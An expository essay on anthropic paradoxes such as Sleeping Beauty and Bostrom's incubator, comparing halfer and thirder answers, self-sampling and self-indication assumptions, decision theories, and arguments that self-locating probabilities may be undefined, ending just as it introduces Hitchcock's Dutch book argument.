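# Anthropic paradoxes: choosing correctly where subjective probabilities may be undefined

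## Sleeping Beauty, duplicated people and the terms of the debate

Anthropic paradoxes are puzzles about agents who do not know which person, which copy or which moment of their own life they are. In the best known, researchers wake a woman once or twice and wipe her memory in between. In others, a machine creates either one person or two identical people. Someone in such a position can know exactly how the experiment works and still wonder how likely she is to be, say, the second copy rather than the first. Philosophers have argued over the answer since the 1990s, and some doubt that there is one. This raises the practical question of whether she can choose correctly even if there is no right answer.

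Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that there can be a correct choice even where subjective probabilities may be undefined. He sets the disputed probabilities aside and works out the decision from things all parties accept, such as the fairness of the coin. Judging whether that can work requires knowing exactly what the parties dispute.

### The Sleeping Beauty experiment

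On Sunday, researchers explain the experiment to a woman called Sleeping Beauty and put her to sleep. They then toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings feel alike, and nobody tells her what day it is. Each time she wakes, the researchers ask for her credence in heads. A credence is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly an agent believes something.

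Robert Stalnaker named the Sleeping Beauty puzzle after learning of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff's larger subject was personal identity. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, imagines a person and a duplicate who exchange their bodies bit by bit while unconscious, and claims that one and the same person will experience both awakenings. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, reached essentially the same puzzle from game theory, as one example in a study of decision makers who forget. They offered two rules for what such a person should believe. The first uses the long-run frequency of each kind of waking, which is 1/3 each for heads wakings, first wakings after tails and second wakings after tails. The second keeps the probability of each whole course of events and divides it equally among the wakings within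 it, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 respectively. They took no firm view on which rule was right.

The philosopher Jamie Dreier posted the puzzle to a Usenet newsgroup in March 1999 (Dreier 1999, *The Case of Sleeping Beauty*), crediting it to an MIT graduate student whose name he did not know, and received both answers the same day. One reader replied that the heads and tails wakings are identical, so Beauty learns nothing and should stay at 1/2. Another asked people to imagine a million runs, which would produce 1.5 million wakings, only half a million of them after heads. Dreier admitted that he kept wavering between the two answers.

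He also identified what makes the question odd. Probability theory usually treats an event as a set of possible worlds. "The coin landed heads" picks out such a set, but "Today is Monday" does not, because a world in which Beauty wakes twice contains both a Monday and a Tuesday. A credence about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world is like, is a self-locating probability. Dreier pointed out that such credences are common, since anyone who suspects that her watch is fast has one. A world probability is the ordinary probability of a whole course of events, with no reference to who one is in it. Both camps accept that the world probability of heads is 1/2. They disagree about what Beauty's credence in heads should be once she is awake and unsure of the day.

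### Elga's argument for 1/3

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought the problem to philosophers. Elga did not want to rest his case on long-run frequencies or bets, so he derived the answer from two comparisons. The possible situations are H1 (heads, Monday), T1 (tails, Monday) and T2 (tails, Tuesday).

Suppose the researchers tell Beauty, just after she wakes, that the coin landed tails. She then knows that she is in T1 or T2. The two feel the same to her, and the same facts about the world hold in both, so even a very restricted principle of indifference requires equal credence in each. Her credences in T1 and T2 must have stood in the same ratio before she heard the news, so P(T1) = P(T2).

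For the other comparison, Elga changes the timing of the toss. The researchers have to wake her on Monday either way, so they could toss the coin after that waking. Her credence should not depend on which schedule they use. Suppose they then tell her that it is Monday. Her credence in heads is now her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads, which is surely 1/2. So H1 and T1 are equally likely given that it is Monday, and P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3. H1 is the only heads waking, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Those who accept this answer are called thirders.

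Elga acknowledged that this result violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. In a weak form, the principle requires that if you are sure you will hold a certain credence tomorrow, with no new information and no mental mishap in between, you should hold it today. Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday and 1/3 on Monday, although she knew she would wake and the drug has not yet affected her memory. She could even have predicted the change. Elga explains that Beauty's position in time has become relevant to the coin. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, so her overall credence is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

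Other thirders think that Beauty does learn something. A reader in Dreier's thread imagined Rip van Winkle in the next bed, with the researchers waking him on both days regardless of the coin. When Rip wakes, there are four equally likely cases, since the coin may have landed heads or tails and the day may be Monday or Tuesday. Beauty is in the same position except that she also knows she is awake, which rules out the case of heads and Tuesday and leaves three equally likely cases. Dreier thought this a good point but found "I have been awakened" strange evidence. Beauty cannot have it in advance, since on Sunday she knows only that she will wake at some time, and she can never learn the opposite.

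### Lewis's argument for 1/2

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001, accepting the comparison between the two tails wakings but rejecting the one about Monday. His argument starts on Sunday, when Beauty knows that the coin is fair and has credence 1/2 in heads. Lewis holds that a rational person changes her credence in something only when she gets new evidence that bears on it. When Beauty wakes, she learns that she is in H1, T1 or T2, but she was already certain that she would find herself in such a state however the coin fell, so this is no evidence about the coin. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, all of it on H1. By indifference, T1 and T2 each get 1/4. People who hold that Beauty's credence in heads on waking should be 1/2 are called halfers.

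This answer also leads to a difficulty if the researchers now tell her that it is Monday. She rules out T2, and her credence in heads rises to (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If the toss is still to come, she is two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads. Lewis accepted this, and held that learning it is Monday gives her evidence about the future. Winkler (2017), in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, calls this position hard to maintain.

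Double-halfers try to avoid both consequences by assigning heads a credence of 1/2 when Beauty wakes and keeping it at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. They must therefore either depart from the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence or deny that the rule applies to evidence such as "it is Monday".

Winkler estimates that there were about a hundred articles on the problem by 2017, with thirders dominant and "objectors" holding that it has no correct answer because it cannot be well posed. The debate continues partly because the axioms of probability do not settle it. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, points out that an outside observer needs only two outcomes, heads and tails, with probability 1/2 each, and that no event built from those has probability 1/3. Elga's calculation uses a larger space of outcomes, each pairing a coin result with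 a day. The axioms do not determine how to spread credence over this larger space from the probabilities on the smaller one, so some further principle is needed.

Barlow then shows that when the number of wakings depends on the coin, no assignment of probabilities satisfies three principles that each seem right. The first is that Beauty should be indifferent between wakings within one world. The second is that if she knows she is in the Monday waking, she should agree about the coin with an outsider who knows that the Monday waking takes place. The third is that her credence in heads, before she learns the day, should equal the known chance. Giving up the third principle leaves the thirder's probabilities. Lewis kept it, and so had to give up the agreement with the outsider.

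### The incubator and the two sampling assumptions

Lewis's argument depends on the credence Beauty had on Sunday, and the dispute is over whether anything has happened since to change it. In Nick Bostrom's incubator, introduced in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), nobody has an earlier credence to start from. A machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. It creates one person in a dark room if the coin lands heads, and two people in separate dark rooms if it lands tails. (Bostrom had heads and tails the other way round; Armstrong's ordering, used here, matches the Sleeping Beauty story.) Everyone the machine creates knows how it works. If you find yourself in one of the rooms, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

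You did not exist earlier, so you have no earlier credence to preserve, and a halfer in this case needs another reason to answer 1/2. Philosophers now group the possible answers under two general principles.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is to keep the ordinary odds of each world and then, within each world, to reason as a random member of a chosen group of observers there. That group is the reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is to reason as a random member of all possible observers, so that worlds with more observers gain weight. (Bostrom used the name SIA for the extra weight alone; the wording here is Armstrong's.) If a world *w* has probability P(*w*) and contains *n*(*w*) observers in your situation, your credence that you are one particular observer in it is

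$$\text{SSA: } \frac{P(w)}{n(w)} \qquad\qquad \text{SIA: } \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(w')\,n(w')}$$

where the SSA formula takes the reference class to be just the observers in your situation. Applied to Beauty, with each waking counted as an observer, the sum in the SIA formula is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 3/2, and every possible waking gets (1/2) ÷ (3/2) = 1/3.

| Beauty's credence | SSA (halfer) | SIA (thirder) |
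|---|---|---|
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads and Tuesday | 0 | 0 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, day unknown | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday, coin unknown | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The SSA column depends on the reference class. If the class includes a trillion unrelated people along with Beauty, finding oneself in her position at all is about twice as likely on tails as on heads, which lowers the SSA answer to roughly 1/3. SIA gives 1/3 either way, provided the class includes everyone she might be.

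The numbers are the same for the incubator, with rooms in place of days. Bostrom added that the first person has a black beard and the second, if there is one, has a white beard. Seeing the color of your beard when the lights come on corresponds to learning the day. If it is black, your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3 under SSA and from 1/3 to 1/2 under SIA.

Bostrom argues that it is incoherent to give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after you see that your beard is black, on the ground that the coin is fair and you have learned nothing about it. A white beard would have proved tails. If one possible finding would raise your credence in tails, the other must lower it, so seeing a black beard must make heads more likely. The same reasoning counts against double-halfers, who hold that Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, although learning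 that it was Tuesday would have proved tails. Bostrom adopted SSA's verdict on the incubator only as a working assumption, and later in the book argued for another model.

### From credence to choice

Suppose someone offers Beauty a choice each time she wakes. Armstrong observes that settling on SSA or SIA would still not determine what she should do. She can be nearly certain that if she wakes twice she will decide the same way both times, since she will be in the same state of mind with the same information. Her two choices are linked decisions, meaning that they cannot vary independently. Theories of rational choice disagree about whether she may take that link into account.

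A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act they would most like to learn they had done. Winkler shows how the two theories differ with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the prisoners are identical twins who have always made the same decisions in identical situations and who need not care about each other. Suppose, for example, that each serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess, but if only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. A twin who follows CDT reasons that his choice has no effect on his brother's, and that confessing saves him time whatever his brother does, because he goes free instead of serving one year, or serves five years instead of ten. He confesses, so does his brother, and both serve five years. A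 twin who follows EDT reasons that if he stays silent, his brother has very probably stayed silent too. He would rather learn that he had stayed silent than that he had confessed, so he stays silent. His brother does too, and both serve one year.

Beauty's choices on Monday and Tuesday are related much like the choices of two twins. Her Monday choice is excellent evidence of what she will choose on Tuesday, but it does not cause that choice, because she will have forgotten everything.

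She could also choose the best policy from Sunday's point of view. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a chance of each action, to every observation. Since all her wakings present her with the same observation, any policy treats them alike, so she can adopt "guess tails whenever you wake" but not "guess heads on Monday and tails on Tuesday". For each policy, she can work out the result if the coin lands heads and the result if it lands tails, weight each by 1/2, and choose the policy with the highest total. That policy is ex ante optimal, meaning best as judged before the experiment starts. The calculation uses world probabilities and requires no credence about what day it is. Winkler grants that Beauty can always do this, whatever her credences, but adds that her credences should still be reliable guides.

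Updateless decision theory (UDT) generalizes this method. An agent chooses the policy that is best by the probabilities she held before observing anything, and follows it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function everywhere it is computed, which for Beauty means at every waking at once.

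## What it means for a self-locating probability to be undefined

On Sunday, Beauty can choose a policy without deciding what the probability that it is Monday will be when she wakes. Whether this leaves anything out depends partly on whether that probability exists. Several writers think it doesn't, though they don't all mean the same thing by this.

### Unknown, disputed, imprecise and undefined

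Suppose the researchers toss a bent coin and do not tell Beauty how bent it is. The chance of heads is then a definite number that she does not know, and enough test tosses would reveal it.

A probability can also be disputed, as when halfers and thirders assume that there is a right answer to what Beauty's credence in heads should be and argue about what it is. Schwarz (2025) asks how she should update so that her new beliefs are as accurate as possible in expectation, given that the drug stops her from keeping whatever she learned on Monday. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads while dreaming, but that her credence falls below 1/2 once she wakes and takes into account that the researchers woke her today. Ackermans thinks that Lewis's followers must accept this by their own principles. The dispute has lasted a quarter of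 a century, but that does not show that the question lacks an answer.

An undefined probability is also different from an imprecise one. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, many philosophers would give a range, such as 10% to 80%. They think that even a perfect reasoner with this evidence should refuse to name a single number.

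Elga disagrees, because he sees no good account of how someone with such a range should choose. He imagines offering her two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. The first costs her $10 if H is true and pays $15 if it is false. The second pays $15 if H is true and costs $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both cannot be sensible. Anyone with a sharp credence will accept at least one, since the first is favorable whenever that credence is below 60% and the second whenever it is above 40%. If her range is 10% to 80%, each bet seems optional on its own, and nothing prevents her from refusing both. She could bet by the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then her betting odds would be exact even though her evidence is too vague to fix her credence. Elga adds that a rule requiring sharp credences could still allow people with the same evidence to have different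 ones.

Probability theory assigns numbers only to events, so a phrase that does not pick out an event has an undefined probability, and even giving a range for it would be a mistake. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, cites Joseph Bertrand's problem of finding the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc gives 1/4. "Somewhere between 1/4 and 1/2" would be a poor answer because the question is incomplete, rather than vague, until someone says how to choose the chord.

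Beauty knows exactly how her experiment works, so her case is quite different from that of the stranger's bag. If her credence about the day has no defined value, it must be because something is wrong with the question. Anyone who claims this also needs to explain, as Elga demands, how she should then choose.

### Counting awakenings or counting experiments

The mildest form of the claim is that the question put to Beauty is ambiguous. Groisman, in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* (2008), starts from the premise that words such as "the coin landed heads" define an event only together with a set-up in which it may or may not occur. Beauty's story contains two set-ups, the toss and the awakening. Half of all tosses land heads, but only a third of all awakenings follow heads. So "Beauty's credence in heads" has no single value until someone specifies the set-up.

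Groisman illustrates this with a machine that tosses a fair coin many times. After each heads it puts one green ball in a box, and after each tails it puts in two red ones. After *N* tosses the box holds about *N*/2 green balls and *N* red ones. The probability that the machine puts in a green ball on a given toss is 1/2, while the probability of drawing a green ball from the box at the end is (*N*/2)/(3*N*/2) = 1/3. (Groisman also calls this 1/3 the average number of green balls per toss, but that average is 1/2.) These two probabilities don't contradict each other, and he thinks the two answers to Sleeping Beauty don't either.

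The same split appears when we ask whether Beauty's credences are calibrated, meaning that the things she believes to degree 1/3 turn out true a third of the time, and likewise for other numbers. Suppose she goes through the experiment 1,000 times, with 500 heads and 500 tails, so that she wakes 1,500 times. If her credence in heads is 1/3 at every awakening, she is calibrated per awakening, because 500 of the 1,500 awakenings follow heads. But the coin lands heads in 500 of the 1,000 experiments, so to be calibrated per experiment she would need a credence of 1/2.

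Scoring her errors does not settle the matter either. Let the penalty for a credence *p* in heads be the square of its distance from the truth, which is (1 − *p*)² if the coin landed heads and *p*² if it landed tails. The expected total depends on how often she pays:

$$\text{per awakening: } \tfrac12(1-p)^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2p^2 \qquad\qquad \text{per experiment: } \tfrac12(1-p)^2+\tfrac12\,p^2$$

The first total is smallest at *p* = 1/3 and the second at *p* = 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *Why Sleeping Beauty Is Lost in Time* (2016) points out that both camps can do both calculations. It concludes that they must be solving different problems, since neither has made an arithmetic error.

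Armstrong had claimed that questions about anthropic probability have no answer, but he later came to a similar view, that there are several questions, each with its own answer. Suppose that a small universe containing one copy of you and a large universe containing *ω* copies are equally likely, and that the whole process repeats many times. The proportion of your copies who live in large universes is *ω*/(1 + *ω*), as SIA implies, while the proportion of universes that are large is 1/2, as SSA implies. A third question is what proportion of the universes containing someone with exactly your experiences are large. If every copy watches its own string of random bits, that proportion changes over time. With two copies in the large universe, it is 1/2 before anyone has seen a bit, 3/5 after one bit, and approaches 2/3 as the copies see more bits. Each question is well posed, and Armstrong holds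 that which one matters depends on the decision being made.

Luna's *Sleeping Beauty* (2020) sets out a serious difficulty for Groisman's version. Most people accept that someone who knows two claims are either both true or both false should be equally confident of both. Beauty knows that the coin landed heads if and only if she is now in a heads awakening, yet Groisman's version has her give the first claim 1/2 and the second 1/3. The box does not resolve this conflict, since the ball that comes out at the end need not come from any particular toss. Elga relied on the principle in his original argument when he worked out Beauty's credence in being in the heads awakening and took it to be her credence in heads.

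Luna nevertheless sides with Groisman and rejects the principle for cases of this kind. "The coin landed heads" is about which world is actual, while "I am in a heads awakening" is about a centered world, a world with a particular person and time marked in it. Luna suggests that these two kinds of possibility may not fit into a single probability space. If they don't, the claim that one statement is true whenever the other is may not be well defined.

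Luna argues that Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 by contrasting her with someone who hears about two rooms. In one room, somebody tosses a fair coin. In the other, somebody draws one of three cards, one marked "heads" and two marked "tails". The six combinations of coin and card are equally likely. If the person learns that the coin and card match, three combinations remain and only one has heads, so their credence in heads should drop to 1/3. The match is evidence for tails because it was twice as likely if the coin landed tails. Beauty's awakening also matches her coin, but it was certain to, so she learns nothing from the match.

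Even if this is right about the coin, it leaves Beauty with a credence of 1/2 in one claim and 1/3 in another, although she is certain that the two are either both true or both false. Luna notes that Groisman reasoned in line with the principle in later work. We can keep both the ambiguity and the principle if we place the ambiguity in how Beauty's errors are scored. If her errors count once per awakening, her best credence is 1/3 for both claims, and if they count once per experiment, it is 1/2 for both. There is still no single answer until someone chooses how to count.

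### No draw picks out today

*Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, a 2024 essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that Groisman's machine fills the box with the results of many tosses and then, as a separate step, draws a ball at random. Beauty's experiment has no counterpart to that draw, since nobody picks her present awakening from a pool that spans many experiments. If the machine tossed once, filled the box and drew one ball, green would come up half the time. A thirder would reply that the machine should draw twice after tails, which would reopen the dispute over what to average.

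The sequel, *Lessons from Failed Attempts to Model Sleeping Beauty Problem*, objects on similar grounds that Elga's three equally likely cases would fit an experiment in which the researchers pick one of the three awakenings at random and set the coin to match, instead of tossing it. Both essays hold that there is a correct way to treat "this awakening" as a random sample, and that at least one camp has it wrong. Other writers deny that it is a sample of anything.

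1. A claim has a probability only if some process could have made it true or false.
2. If the coin lands tails, the Monday awakening and the Tuesday awakening both take place.
3. No process then selects one of them to be today.
4. So, given tails, there is no probability that today is Monday.

A commenter on the first essay compares the problem to spending $1 from an electronic account that holds $100. It makes no sense to ask how likely it is that you spent the first dollar, because the account is only a total and nothing distinguishes one of its dollars from another.

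Dadadarren's LessWrong post *Sleeping Beauty Problem, Anthropic Principle and Perspective Reasoning* traces the error to mixing two viewpoints. From her own viewpoint, Beauty can pick out today without describing it, because it is the day she is experiencing. To treat Monday and Tuesday as two members of one class, she has to think like an outsider, for whom neither day is special. Asking "which of the two awakenings is today?" requires both viewpoints at once. Dadadarren does accept some probabilities about the day. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty only once, on Tuesday if the coin lands heads and on Monday if it lands tails. The probability that today is Monday is then 1/2, because the toss decides the day.

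This would also defend the double-halfers, who keep their credence in heads at 1/2 when Beauty learns that it is Monday. The objection that they break the standard rule for revising credences works only if Beauty already had a credence about the day. On Dadadarren's account she had none, so she has nothing to update when she learns the day.

Burock reaches a similar diagnosis without appealing to viewpoints, and he denies that the problem is specific to observers. Suppose one box holds a single marble and another holds a hundred, and someone shows you a marble. If she chose a box by a coin toss and then took a marble from it, the marble is equally likely to have come from either box. If she chose at random from all 101 marbles, the odds are 100 to 1 that it came from the box with a hundred. Without knowing how she chose, you cannot tell which answer applies. Burock argues that there is no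 selection procedure in the incubator case, and that SSA and SIA are only instructions to reason as if there were one.

Burock goes further and claims that if observers' experiences are indistinguishable, the number of observers does not affect classical probabilities, just as a thousand marbles that nobody can tell apart would count as one outcome. The claim about marbles seems wrong, because a blind draw from a bag of a thousand identical green marbles and one red one will almost certainly produce green. The number of marbles matters because somebody draws one, so Burock's argument has to rest on the absence of such a draw among observers.

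The absence of a draw is more obvious when people are copied. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Anthropic Trilemma*, another LessWrong post, considers a person who is copied 99 times in a row. After the first copying, it seems that she has a 50% chance of being the original, and if she is, she has a 50% chance of still being the original after the second. Multiplying the chances for all 99 copyings gives 0.5⁹⁹, which is practically zero. A dissenting view in the same discussion is that multiplying is a mistake and that the chance after the 99th copying is still 50%. If only the original goes into the machine each time, 100 people exist at the end, and dividing credence evenly among them gives 1/100. People who agree on every physical event in the story can still defend any of these three answers.

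The natural reply is Elga's principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to two situations in the same world if the person in them can't tell them apart, even if no random process chose between them. More generally, credences don't require a random process. No lottery decided whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but Elga observes in his paper on sharp probabilities that one should be very close to 50% confident that it was. Credences measure ignorance, and Beauty doesn't know which day it is, so she can have a credence about it.

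The indifference principle divides credence equally between the two tails awakenings, but it does not determine the total credence in tails, which is what halfers and thirders disagree about. It is also unclear how to apply the principle to the repeated copying case, where one can divide credence evenly at each step or only at the end.

The statistician Radford Neal put a blunter objection to Dadadarren. Beauty could break down the door, go outside and ask someone what day it is, and Neal asked how an answer she could get that way could have no probability. Dadadarren replied that "today is Monday" is a meaningful statement but has no probability.

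Neal then described a decision that seems to require one. Beauty will earn $120 for completing the experiment. While awake, she remembers that she also agreed to take part in another study on Monday afternoon, which pays $120 + *X*. If she leaves, she loses the $120, and if it is already Tuesday, she has missed the other study too. A thirder's credence that it is Monday is 2/3, so she leaves if 2/3 × (120 + *X*) is more than 120, that is, if *X* exceeds $60. A halfer's credence is 3/4, so she leaves if *X* exceeds $40.

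Neal checked these answers against long-run earnings. Let *p* be the small chance that Beauty remembers the other study at any given awakening. If she always leaves when she remembers, her average earnings are approximately

$$\left(1-\tfrac32 p\right)120 + p\,(120+X) = 120 + p\,(X-60)$$

dollars, so leaving pays when *X* is more than $60. Neal took this as support for the thirder. Yet the probability that today is Monday appears nowhere in the formula. It depends on the coin, the chance of remembering and the rule "leave whenever you remember". The example shows that Beauty needs a way to decide, and Neal's own check supplies one without the number that Dadadarren says is missing.

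### Copies that merge

In the cases so far, the number of awakenings has been clear. SSA and SIA both use the number of observers in each world, so neither works if that number does not exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this possibility in *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009). He imagines creatures whose brains are flat sheets and who reproduce by splitting the sheet through its thickness. If the two halves process the same signals in step, it is unclear whether there is one mind before the split and two afterward. The halves can separate gradually, with no exact moment at which one process becomes two. It is also unclear whether a computer program running on three processors at once has three times as much experience as it would on one.

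A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* considers two minds that differ by a single bit. The commenter would count them as two people if the bit eventually makes one a Sufi and the other a Mennonite, but as one person again if later processing erases the difference. If "how many people?" has no firm answer in such cases, neither does "how likely am I to be this one?", at least if the probability comes from counting people.

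Yudkowsky supposes for the sake of argument that copies do add weight, and describes a way to win the lottery. You are a computer program, and you buy a ticket in a quantum lottery with odds of a billion to one. The lottery must be quantum so that, on the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, every ticket wins in some branch of the universe. You suspend yourself before the draw. If you lose, you wake up. If you win, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, runs them for ten seconds while they all see that they have won, then merges them back into one program that continues running.

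If you multiply each branch's weight by the number of copies in it, losing gets a weight of about 1 and winning gets a weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000. You should then be about 99.9% confident that you will wake up to find you have won. Yudkowsky works through the possible responses and is unhappy with all of them.

If you accept the result, a little computing power would let you steer your future experience into a branch of your choice, though nobody else would notice anything unusual.

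Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. Write *W*₅ and *W*₁₅ for seeing a win at those times, and *L*₅ for seeing a loss after five seconds. Anyone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen, and likewise for losing, so the ordinary rules of probability require

$$P(W_{15}) = P(W_{15}\mid W_5)\,P(W_5) + P(W_{15}\mid L_5)\,P(L_5) \approx 1\times 0.999 + 0\times 0.001 = 0.999$$

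Bostrom's proposal puts *P*(*W*₁₅) at about one in a billion. Your expectations about your own future would then not behave like probabilities at all.

A more drastic response is to deny that there is any fact about which future person will be you. Yudkowsky says that on this view he has no more reason to anticipate being himself in five seconds than being Britney Spears. This view would remove the question, but he could not believe that a selfish man might calmly jump off a cliff because somebody else would hit the ground.

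You could instead deny that copies add weight, but Yudkowsky sees two problems with that. First, in a big enough universe, at least one brain with your exact experiences forms by chance (a Boltzmann brain). If the number of copies does not matter, having far more copies who lead ordinary lives does not make you less likely to be that brain. Second, the lottery trick may still work, since each copy could look at a slightly different scene and forget the difference before merging.

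He ended by observing that quantum branching never causes this trouble, since splitting and merging branches preserves their total weight. He could not see what rule would do the same for programs, which can gain and lose processors freely, and he left the problem open.

The most promising reply in the comments is that when a trillion programs merge into one, perhaps all but one of them cease to exist. Your chance of waking as a winner is then 99.9%, but your chance of being the winner who continues is only about one in a trillion. Your chance of waking as a loser is about one in a thousand, so among those who continue, losers again outnumber winners by a billion to one, and no rule of probability fails. But it is strange to count a merger as about a trillion deaths when every memory survives it. Another commenter pointed out that a winner could avoid the merger by spending the prize on hardware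 and running the copies in step forever. The answer then depends on whether copies in perfect step count as many or as one, which was the original question.

A commenter who had worked on such puzzles since 1997 spent years looking for rules that would make these probabilities work. He eventually gave up and decided that a decision theory for agents who can copy and merge themselves should not use such probabilities. Yudkowsky was drawn to the opposite view. Even if he resolved to care only about future versions of himself who win the lottery, and to call only those people Yudkowsky, he would still expect to wake up the next day, see the losing numbers and wonder what had gone wrong. This is some reason to think that the question "what will I see next?" has an answer that does not depend on how one defines oneself, but it does not show how to calculate that answer.

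### What survives each argument

Even if the argument from ambiguity succeeds, Beauty can still use the fair coin and the schedule of awakenings to calculate two numbers, one per awakening and the other per experiment. She lacks only a reason to prefer one of them.

If there is no random draw, Sleeping Beauty has no defined credence that today is Monday, and a copied person has none that she is the original. Elga's derivation of 1/3 also fails, because it begins by comparing the probabilities of the two tails awakenings. But everyone agrees that the coin toss is a random process, and Dadadarren and Burock both still reason from its odds.

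Doubts about counting minds affect fewer cases. They do not affect Sleeping Beauty, who has one brain and wakes on a definite number of days, but wherever programs merge or brains divide, SSA and SIA would lack the count they need. The odds of the lottery are still a billion to one. In Yudkowsky's version, that figure is strictly the weight of a branch, since every result occurs in some branch. In an ordinary lottery, it is a probability about the world, and copying afterward cannot change which ticket wins.

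## Why betting behaviour does not reveal the probability

One could offer Beauty bets when she wakes and see which she accepts, to try to find out whether she has a credence in heads and what it is. Philosophers have long measured credences this way. They have also used bets to argue that a rational person's credences must obey the rules of probability.

### Reading a credence from a bet

Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow, and the most Ann will pay for it is 60p. If she only wants money, and values each extra pound equally, it is natural to conclude that her credence in rain is 60%. Bradley and Leitgeb note in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* that some writers define a credence by betting behaviour, so that Ann's 60% is simply her willingness to pay 60p. Bradley and Leitgeb need only the weaker claim that someone who is 50% confident of something may rationally accept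 a bet on it that pays at least twice the stake, other things being equal.

Now suppose Ann would also pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. She would spend £1.20 on the two tickets, exactly one of them would pay £1, and she would lose 20p whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Ann's mistake is that her credences add up to 120%. Similar arguments, with bets at different times, support the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence.

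As Armstrong notes, these arguments are compatible with many starting points. Ann would be safe from a Dutch book if she were 60% confident of rain and 40% of dry weather, but also at 30% and 70%. Beauty's case looks more promising, because halfers and thirders start from the same credence on Sunday.

### One coupon, four pairings

In Armstrong's version of the problem, someone offers Beauty a coupon every time she wakes. It costs *x* pounds and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most she should pay? Assume for now that she wants as much money as possible in total and doesn't mind at which awakening she gets it. (Beauties with other goals can value the same coupon differently.)

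Let *q* be her credence in tails, which is 1/2 if she is a halfer who uses SSA and 2/3 if she is a thirder who uses SIA. If she follows CDT, she ignores her choice at any other awakening, because whatever she does there adds the same amount to her expected total whether or not she buys now. Buying now is worth

$$q(1-x)-(1-q)x = q-x$$

and she should buy at any price below *q*.

If she follows EDT, she takes buying now as a sign that she also buys at the other awakening. Buying is then good news about two purchases if the coin landed tails, and about one if it landed heads:

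$$q\cdot 2(1-x)-(1-q)x = 2q-(1+q)x$$

This is positive when *x* is below 2*q*/(1 + *q*), which is 2/3 for a halfer and 4/5 for a thirder.

| Highest acceptable price | Halfer (SSA) | Thirder (SIA) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 2/3 | 4/5 |

In odds, a price of 1/2 is even odds on tails, 2/3 is 2 to 1, and 4/5 is 4 to 1. After tails, Beauty wakes twice and expects to buy twice; SIA doubles the coin's even odds for the first reason and EDT for the second. A thirder who follows EDT doubles the odds twice, to 4 to 1, because she counts the second awakening once in her credence and again in her winnings.

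Before the experiment, always buying has an expected value of ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2, which is positive below 2/3. The other two prices therefore cost her money on average. At 75p, a thirder who follows EDT buys, gaining 50p after tails and losing 75p after heads, for an average loss of 12.5p per experiment. At 60p, a halfer who follows CDT refuses and misses an average gain of 10p, since always buying would gain her 80p after tails and lose her 60p after heads.

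If Beauty will pay at most 2/3 for the coupon, she may be a thirder who follows CDT or a halfer who follows EDT. Armstrong says that we cannot work out her view of anthropic probability or her decision theory from her actions independently of the other. He adds that it also matters how much responsibility she takes for a result that two identical decisions bring about together. Suppose a thirder who follows EDT credits herself with only half of the joint winnings after tails. She values the coupon at 2/3 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x*, so the most she will pay falls from 4/5 to 2/3. It is doubtful that someone who simply wants money should divide credit this way, but if she did, a third state of mind would lead to the same purchases.

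### Hitchcock's bets against halfers

The coupon shows that some prices are bad on average. A Dutch book would be more decisive, because it guarantees a loss. In *Beauty and the Bets*, Hitchcock (2004) used one to argue that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3.

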